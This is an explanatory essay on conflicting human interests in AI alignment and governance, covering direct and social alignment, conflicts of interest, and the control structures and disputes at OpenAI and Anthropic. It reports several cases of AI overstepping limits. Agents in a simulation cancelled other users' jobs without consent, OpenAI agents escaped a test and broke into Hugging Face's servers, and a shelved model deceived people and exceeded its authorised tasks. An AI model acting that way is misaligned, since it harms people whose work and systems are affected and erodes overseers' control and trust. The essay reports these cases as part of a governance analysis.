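# Conflicting human interests in decisions about AI and the sharing of its benefits

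## Controlling AI and deciding whom it serves

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that once needed human judgment, such as sorting job applications, choosing which news people see or writing software. These systems affect billions of people, but few companies and public bodies build advanced AI models. Most of these developers are in the United States and China, and only a handful can afford to build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

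Those people do not all want the same things. A developer and its rival want the same customers. A government may want military advantage, and an employee may want to keep a job that a model could take over. Economists, political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have studied how such differences affect who gives AI its instructions, who gains from the results, and what happens when the people deciding stand to profit from a particular decision. A better-known worry is that people will lose control of AI altogether. Control matters a great deal, but even if AI systems followed instructions perfectly, people would still have to decide who gives those instructions.

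### Direct and social alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. It involves both whether people can make a system do what they intend and whose intentions count. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

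Korinek and Balwit break direct alignment into three steps: the operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions. Any step can fail. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls his boss and wakes him at eleven at night. Social alignment has the same three steps, but the first is much harder because it involves working out what many people want, and they may disagree.

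Korinek and Balwit simplify by using "operator" for the party that creates, runs and controls a system, and they acknowledge that these may be different parties. With a chatbot, they usually are different. A developer trains the model, another company builds a product on it, and a customer types the request.

Much writing on alignment overlooks this difference. Korinek and Balwit cite the researcher Paul Christiano, who defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. By that definition, an AI that loyally helps a swindler is aligned. Other writers refer to "our" values without saying whose values they mean. *Position: "AI Alignment" Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that work which promotes alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another. Making a model obey more reliably, for instance, would help the swindler at the expense of his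 victims.

### A résumé filter and a news feed

Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure of direct alignment with the example of Ted, a programmer who builds a résumé filter. Ted wants no racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The filter still infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and reproduces the bias in its training data. This harms applicants, and it isn't what Ted wanted either. Korinek's 2021 Brookings article, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, describes a real case in which Amazon used a résumé screener that was biased against women.

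A problem like Ted's can change quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and had vanished by 2026. On gender, the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. An employer who wants equal treatment should object to a gap in either direction. These results suggest that such bias depends on how developers build a model, though an audit of outputs cannot show whether they intended the reversal or overcorrected.

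In the other example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it works. He then learns that it has also sharply increased political polarisation, but he does not change course. This is a case of direct alignment without social alignment.

The same paper gives a second version of Mark's example, which differs only in that the polarisation dismays him. Korinek and Balwit class this version as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, so an engineer cannot tell from the system alone which problem she is looking at. Better engineering will help only if Mark objects to the polarisation.

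The real-world example in the Brookings article is Facebook. According to Frances Haugen, the whistleblower whose disclosures the press published in 2021, the company repeatedly put engagement first, even though its own research had linked Instagram to body-image problems among teenage girls.

The evidence for the polarisation story is weaker than the example assumes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation, the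 gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment in which moving hostile political posts up or down the feed changed affective polarisation.

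The evidence that ranking for engagement makes people hate each other is mixed. There is better evidence that a feed can shift people's politics without their asking for it, and the shift then affects their fellow citizens through elections. People may disagree about whether this is harmful, since some conservatives would call it a correction.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Externalities separate direct from social alignment. Korinek and Balwit list many, including surveillance, manipulation of consumers, unfair rejection of loan applicants, and automation that lowers wages for workers who never dealt with the company responsible. Some externalities are good. For example, a tool for scientific discovery may benefit the public far more than it earns for its maker.

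Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit define it, requires only that society would choose a system's overall balance of good and bad effects, so an aligned system can still harm some people. They think a system that displaces some jobs while creating a lot of value may well be worth having. No general method of combining individual preferences gives a complete and consistent ranking of every option unless one person dictates it, so they settle for a partial ranking. Suppose people agree that A is better than both B and C, but cannot agree about B and C. A socially aligned system must then not pick B or C over A, but the shared preferences don't determine how it should choose between B and C.

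Larger groups have fewer such agreements. A company's staff and shareholders may agree on a lot, a nation on less, and humanity on even less. Korinek and Balwit's examples of near-universal agreement include avoiding human extinction, keeping humans involved in the gravest decisions made by autonomous weapons, and ensuring that people have enough to live on if AI replaces all human labour.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a group can do worse when each person has a separate AI agent than when everyone shares one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated between four and sixteen researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either a single agent handled everyone's requests, or each researcher had a separate agent that could message the others. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible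 value and the separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Separate agents also did worse in tasks involving a shared clinic calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue of software changes.

Much of the trouble came from inaction rather than selfishness. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people overtook the single agent. GPT and Qwen agents did often cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent, but the group usually scored higher in runs where this happened. The experimenters also fixed the value of each job in advance, whereas outside a simulation people often fight over that value.

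### Conflicting interests and conflicts of interest

Parties have conflicting interests when they want outcomes that cannot all happen. This differs from a conflict of interest, in which a single decision-maker has a duty to others and also a private stake that could bias the decision.

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguished a primary interest, which a professional has a duty to serve, from a secondary interest, which might unduly influence her judgment. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes Thompson's examples, which are a patient's welfare or the validity of research for the primary interest and financial gain for the secondary.

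A committee of the US Institute of Medicine later drew on Thompson's work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee stressed that a conflict of interest is a risk that exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Most secondary interests are respectable. Ambition and loyalty to friends can bias judgment just as money can, but rules focus on money because it is easier to measure. Saying that a doctor has a conflict of interest describes her situation and implies nothing about her character.

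People in that position tend to reply that others should judge them by their decisions. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, most of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and the experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. That last difficulty looks especially serious for AI, because a developer often knows more about a new model than anyone outside the company.

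Two developers competing for the same customers have conflicting interests. Competition alone does not give them a conflict of interest, because neither has a duty to look after the other. Korinek and Balwit consider such competition socially acceptable, even though each firm may inflict large losses on its rival, as long as both obey the law and consumers benefit.

A regulator who owns shares in a firm she regulates has a conflict of interest. Her primary interest is the public's safety, and her secondary interest is the share price. The conflict exists before she has ruled on anything, and it remains even if all her rulings turn out to be right. Selling the shares ends it, but the firm and the public will still want different rules, because their interests conflict whoever the regulator is.

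A company deciding whether its own model is safe enough to sell is harder to classify. Its interests conflict with those of the people an accident would hurt, because the company keeps the revenue while much of the harm would fall on strangers. Whether it also has a conflict of interest depends on whether it owes those strangers an honest judgment. If the law, its charter or its public promises make it the judge of the model's safety, safety is a primary interest, revenue is a secondary one, and the same executives are responsible for both.

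The executives might object that earning a return for shareholders is also a duty. They would then face what the committee called a conflict of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither clearly takes priority. The committee's example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but must also protect the people the patient might infect. The right description matters because disclosure, recusal or a sale of shares can deal with many conflicts of interest, whereas parties with conflicting interests have to bargain, vote or go to court.

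### The parties and what they control

| Party | What it can grant | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Access to models, safeguards, information about risks | A model's release, particular uses, outside inspection |
| Investors | Money for chips, data centres and staff | Further funding and, where they hold votes, some company decisions |
| Governments | Contracts, subsidies, permits, legal protection | Sales, exports, mergers and harmful uses |
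| Workers | Skill, labour, knowledge of what happens inside a company | Projects, if enough of them refuse or leave |
| Users | Revenue, data, attention | A product's success, if they have somewhere else to go |
| People in countries without developers | Customers, data, labour, raw materials, support for treaties | Sale and use at home, through their own governments |

These powers are very uneven. Korinek and Balwit describe how employees, consumers and shareholders can press a company to give up conduct they consider unethical, and Korinek's Brookings article adds venture capitalists, who can choose which firms to back. Such pressure depends on people knowing what a system does, which is one reason he wants regulators to publish assessments of its effects. It also depends on having something the company needs. An engineer who can train a frontier model has leverage, while a call-centre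 worker whose job the model replaces has very little, although the table lists both as workers.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats conflict among an AI system's principals as a source of misalignment in its own right. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. Developers, users, regulators and affected people can all be principals of the same AI system, and the system can work well and openly for some of them at the expense of the rest. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software trained on past arrests guides the police. The communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it.

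People in countries without AI developers are in a similar position on a larger scale. Their governments can restrict a model at home but have no direct say over how a foreign company trains it. If they refuse the model, they may lose its benefits and still be exposed to risks that cross borders.

### Which humans?

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller observed that alignment researchers often picture an AI that serves either one user or all of humanity, and skip the cases in between. A household robot might answer to two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. An AI that advises a platoon would learn mostly from the lieutenant and the sergeants, but the Pentagon office that ordered it, the ordinary soldiers, the enemy and a few thousand civilians would also have a stake in its advice.

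Miller bases his argument on game theory, the mathematical study of how agents with different goals affect one another. He argues that a group whose members have different goals has no collective interest for a single agent to represent, except in special cases such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Alignment "with humans" therefore has no definite meaning while humans disagree. He also warns that if developers learn to align AI with one person and then extend the method to a group, whoever controls the design, training and feedback will end up in control of everyone else.

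More recent work reaches similar conclusions through different arguments. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that human morality varies too much with culture, context and history for a "universally moral" AI to be a well-defined goal. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, rather than simply whether it is aligned.

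Logically, Miller's argument proves less than it seems to. Disagreement rules out a complete ranking of outcomes, but people still agree on how to rank some of them, and a system that respects those agreements is aligned with people in a definite but limited sense. People with opposed interests can also prefer the same compromise to a fight. Miller's practical warning is much harder to dismiss, because somebody has to choose whose feedback trains a model, and currently that is usually the developer.

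The most forceful reply is that all of this can wait. *Aligned to whom?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls it moot to ask whose values a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) should have. It argues that nobody can yet put any particular goal into an AI, and that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Very few people, whatever their religion or politics, want all life on Earth destroyed, so it argues that they can support an international ban without first agreeing on what a safe superintelligence should do.

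The reply goes further, arguing that it is dangerous even to ask whom superintelligence should serve, because governments that see it as a prize will race to win it. The reply calls superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Should the question ever need an answer, *If Anyone Builds It* suggests coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. It insists that even this proposal should not delay a ban.

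Miller answers the claim of consensus by pointing out that some people want humanity to die out, including voluntary-extinction activists and some anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring children into the world. This is a weak objection, because near-universal agreement is a reasonable standard for a policy, and few policies come as close to it as avoiding extinction.

A more serious limit of the reply is that it only addresses superintelligence. People already use weaker systems that follow instructions well enough that it matters who instructs them. Mark's feed did what he asked. A landlord's screening software or an army's targeting system can do what its owner wants and leave everyone else worse off, with no risk of extinction. Giving priority to avoiding catastrophe offers no guidance on these systems, because it ranks one outcome as the worst and leaves the others unranked.

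Even with superintelligence, people who all want to survive disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about how likely disaster is. Those who think it unlikely have less reason to give up what they hope to gain. A ban would also hurt some groups more than others. Developers and their investors would lose revenue, some patients would wait longer for treatments, and a country that was behind would have to trust the leading countries to stop as well. Somebody would have to define what the ban covers, inspect the data centres, and decide when, if ever, to lift it.

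## Companies with duties to the public and to investors

For now, the company that builds a frontier model usually decides whether it is safe enough to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have both promised to decide with the public in mind. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter, which ailabwatch examined in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". Because of these promises, both companies have a conflict of interest whenever they judge whether their own models are safe enough to sell.

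### Why sincerity is not enough

Suppose a developer gets a worrying test result a week before a launch. Waiting two months would cost it $5 billion in sales but make a $100 billion accident less likely. If lawsuits and lost customers would make the company pay for a fifth of the damage, it gains from waiting only if the delay cuts the chance of an accident by more than 25 percentage points. If it had to pay for all the damage, the threshold would be five points. The threshold is higher in the first case only because other people bear the rest of the damage. These numbers are invented, and a full calculation would also include what customers lose while they wait.

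Courts can close some of that gap. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders had raised the issue for years, and Meta had resisted them. But lawsuits are slow, and a settlement would be little help after the worst accidents.

The developer also makes its own estimate of the risk. Its staff choose which dangers to test for, when to stop looking, and whether an odd result means a dangerous model or a broken test. The estimate can come out too low without anyone lying, if staff look harder for mistakes in alarming results than in reassuring ones. Employees who own shares have a reason to do that, and so do those who think the world is safer with their company in the lead, because they see delay as a danger in itself. Safety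 researchers may lean the other way, because their work matters more if the danger is real.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that in 2025 OpenAI put its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee chaired by a five-year veteran of the company. The committee's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance expertise with fresh perspectives, but new leaders still work for OpenAI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore placed another body above management, one that should care less about money.

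### OpenAI's nonprofit and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion but had collected only about $130 million by 2019, according to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous history of the company's ownership. Large models cost far more than that. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes evidence from OpenAI's lawyers that Musk, a co-founder and early donor, agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract big investors.

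In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. *Leaked Cap Table* recounts that OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit would get the rest. The cap resembled a windfall clause, a developer's advance promise to give away a set share of extremely large profits. It did little to reduce the temptation to launch too early, because below the cap investors gained from each extra dollar of profit just as they would in any other company.

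The nonprofit's directors had the legal power to overrule everyone. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the directors reportedly believed that he had misled them, for instance by giving one director the false impression that another wanted a third removed. Safety concerns reportedly also played a part, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). About 95% of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and nearly all threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety left.

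By the following spring, Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had also recently left, including some who were dismissed. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on controlling superintelligence, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity to be free to criticise the company.

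The directors had all the legal power they needed, but they lost because much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and a rich company was ready to hire them. Some of the employees who defeated the board also held equity, so they had a financial stake in the result. The episode is still a poor test of safety oversight, because much of the reported complaint concerned Altman's honesty, and many employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

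Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, compare OpenAI's case with that of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the firm's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights, which they had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's board likewise hurt its own cause, Gioino reports, since Altman stayed and many of the people most worried about safety left.

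This is a useful warning, but Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third is Anthropic. Dramatic failures are also easier to see than successes, because there is no crisis when managers quietly drop a reckless plan that they expect the guardians to object to.

### OpenAI since the restructuring

On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced a new structure. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI also removed the profit caps, and all shareholders now hold ordinary stock.

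According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the organisation and, Gioino reports, can veto decisions that affect safety. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

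The Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages have probably fallen since then, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that it closed on about $11 billion more in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's control comes from special voting rights and does not depend on its percentage.

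So the Foundation can overrule the Group, but its directors would mostly be reversing their own decisions, because the two boards have nearly the same members. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also joined the Group's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, who attends as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would also sit only on the Foundation's board. Fried argues that the directors are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were, although he does not expect the current directors to do anything drastic.

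The Foundation also has a conflict of interest. Its stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That total included a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this stake as an advantage because the more the business succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on philanthropy. But it also means that vetoing a profitable model could shrink the Foundation's endowment, and the charitable purpose, though respectable, doesn't reduce that financial interest.

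Some critics wanted the Foundation to have more shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a fair deal would have given it over half. OpenAI's answer was the warrant. A bigger share would have given the Foundation, as the public's representative, more money and more reason to want a high share price.

Musk sued in 2024 and sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court therefore never decided whether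 OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust question was still open at the time of the verdict, SFist reported.

OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk does have a rival AI business, xAI, which gives him a motive but does not make his claim false. Still, it is awkward that a competitor went furthest to enforce OpenAI's promise to humanity. Most people have no practical way to bring such a case, so enforcement falls largely to the state attorneys general.

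### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven people who had left OpenAI the year before, is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. This duty protects them legally if they turn down profit for safety, but it does not require them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

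The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the duty more than a permission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five members with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. They can now elect four of the seven directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains how this works now that Anthropic has five classes of shares.

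| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, in which each of the seven founders has one vote | 50.1% on general matters, including the three directors the Trust does not elect | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
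| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Outside investors cannot outvote the founders or the Trust, however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

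The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect directors who might. It also does not choose everyone who matters to the board's work. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on its nominating committee, which does not have to be fully independent because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. A separate safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

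It is harder to say who can overrule the Trust. Its legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a large enough majority of shareholders could do so, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fried, writing before Anthropic published its filing, called this a kill switch for investors and considered it the best part of the design. Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, Anthropic's insiders now have much of the power that Fried expected outside investors to use.

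Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave them an average of more than $4 billion each. The pledge greatly reduces their personal stake in the share price and probably makes them more willing than ordinary shareholders to lose money for safety, but it cannot make them impartial about a company they built and run.

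Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share that gives them control will disappear. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board difficult. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### The price of waiting

Whoever controls Anthropic will have to meet very large spending commitments. In its amended filing of 2 November 2026, the company disclosed about $895.4 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is nearly seven times the roughly $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

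About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments falls due within twelve months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, which was $16.96 billion for the quarter, or about $68 billion a year. Anthropic isn't about to run out of money, because it already had cash and raised about $107 billion more through its listing and a private share sale. But over $825 billion falls due later, and the company can pay that only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors.

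Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, a slowdown after it more than doubled the quarter before. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, partly because demand exceeded supply and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at high prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations also contributed. Most of the $23.29 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the pressure on the company.

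Mowshowitz cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud deals and owes some payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Under such terms, a developer that holds back a model loses the sales and still has to pay for the computers. Google and Amazon profit from Anthropic's growth both as suppliers and as investors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and about $110 billion to Amazon, and both own large stakes in it. Neither has ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on their chips and so has good reason to keep them happy.

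OpenAI is under similar pressure. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest in it in 2026 depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Those terms give OpenAI a direct incentive to move quickly.

Yet companies sometimes accept commercial setbacks. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

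Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI money. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes. Price cuts and competition could also explain the weak revenue. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for shelving the model, since few businesses want software that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, though a harder case would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

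### The October dismissals

Employees see things that outsiders cannot, and some speak up. Jasmine Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, was among 1,386 signatories of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Outside evaluators can add the view of people whose salaries do not depend on the company. In the autumn of 2026, a dispute at OpenAI cast doubt on both checks.

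In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the evaluators' main technical contact.

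In October OpenAI publicly defended its decision to fire Korbak, Wang and a third researcher, Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but gave no details.

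The three fired researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no examples. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three warned that the firings could frighten their former colleagues into silence.

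There are reasons to take OpenAI's side seriously. Employers rarely publish the details of a dismissal, and a company with valuable secrets has to stop leaks even when the recipient means well. Korbak had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so, which suggests that OpenAI did not fire people for criticism alone. But the three people it dismissed were central to its work with outsiders on safety, and it dismissed them weeks after a report on one of its worst incidents. Most outside commentators believed the researchers, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, though they had no more access to the evidence than anyone else.

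It is a problem that the public cannot tell who is right. OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach, judged it and decided how much to reveal. Even if it acted fairly, an employee answering an evaluator's question now does not know what would get her fired. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence and publish a finding without revealing secrets. It belongs to the Foundation and its chair has no vote on the company's board, so it ought to be able to settle this kind of dispute.

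### What the remedies can correct

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Before the listing, outsiders had to guess at much of Anthropic's structure. ailabwatch complained that most of the shareholders' power over the Trust probably depended on an agreement that nobody outside could read. The filing has since revealed a great deal about votes, holdings and debts. People who know that a company needs to grow quickly have reason to trust its reassurances less, but they cannot tell how much less, and disclosure does not remove the need to grow. Securities law also exists to protect investors. Anthropic warned them that its mission might lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities, but Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

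Recusal works when one person has a stake that her colleagues lack. Musk left OpenAI's board over a conflict of interest because Tesla, the carmaker he ran, was also developing AI, and the remaining directors could still make decisions. But if everyone with shares in a frontier developer recused themselves from a launch decision, hardly anyone who understood the model would be left. Recusal therefore suits trustees and committee members better than engineers, though the trustees then have to rely on what the engineers tell them.

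Separate control lets somebody who does not profit from a launch refuse it. This deals with the motives of the people at the top if they have no stake, which is true of Anthropic's trustees but not of OpenAI's Foundation. It can't make employees stay or replace investors' money. If nobody can remove the guardians, they may do great damage, as Unilever discovered, but if shareholders or founders can remove them, they will tend to back down when a decision becomes very expensive. Fried regards that restraint as a virtue, and for ordinary business decisions it probably is. But the main reason to have guardians is to stop a profitable and dangerous model, and a long halt would also be very expensive.

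Independent testing addresses a different weakness, the lack of reliable information outside the company. It would especially help guardians, who could use it to check what managers tell them. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR verify that it keeps its safety commitments, The Free Press Journal reported. As long as access depends on such promises, the developer chooses the tester, decides what is confidential and can end the visit. Testers also cannot determine by measurement how much risk strangers should have to bear for a company's product. A law could give testers a right of entry, independent funding and permission to publish, and could name someone other than the developer to make the final decision, though the people who write it may also have stakes in the industry.

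## Money and personal stakes in AI rule-making

Legislators and officials would have to make any law that took the final decision about safety away from developers. Developers lobby these people, spend money on their elections and sometimes hire them, and some officials own stakes in AI companies. Giving the decision to a government can therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes bad laws that no company wanted, as well as good laws that companies lobbied for. The first condition is hard to establish because people have different goals for regulation. Wei and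 colleagues heard 14 in 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The second is hard to establish because a law that suits an industry might have passed without its help.

Industry can influence rules without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Donors can help politicians who agree with them and threaten those who don't. Lobbyists can get meetings that ordinary citizens can't. Officials who hope for industry jobs have a reason not to annoy the industry, and former officials who take those jobs bring their contacts. Companies also decide which test results regulators see, and their research grants affect which questions academics study. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to industry capture because AI changes quickly, its makers know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies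 hold most of the resources.

### Why companies organise and the public does not

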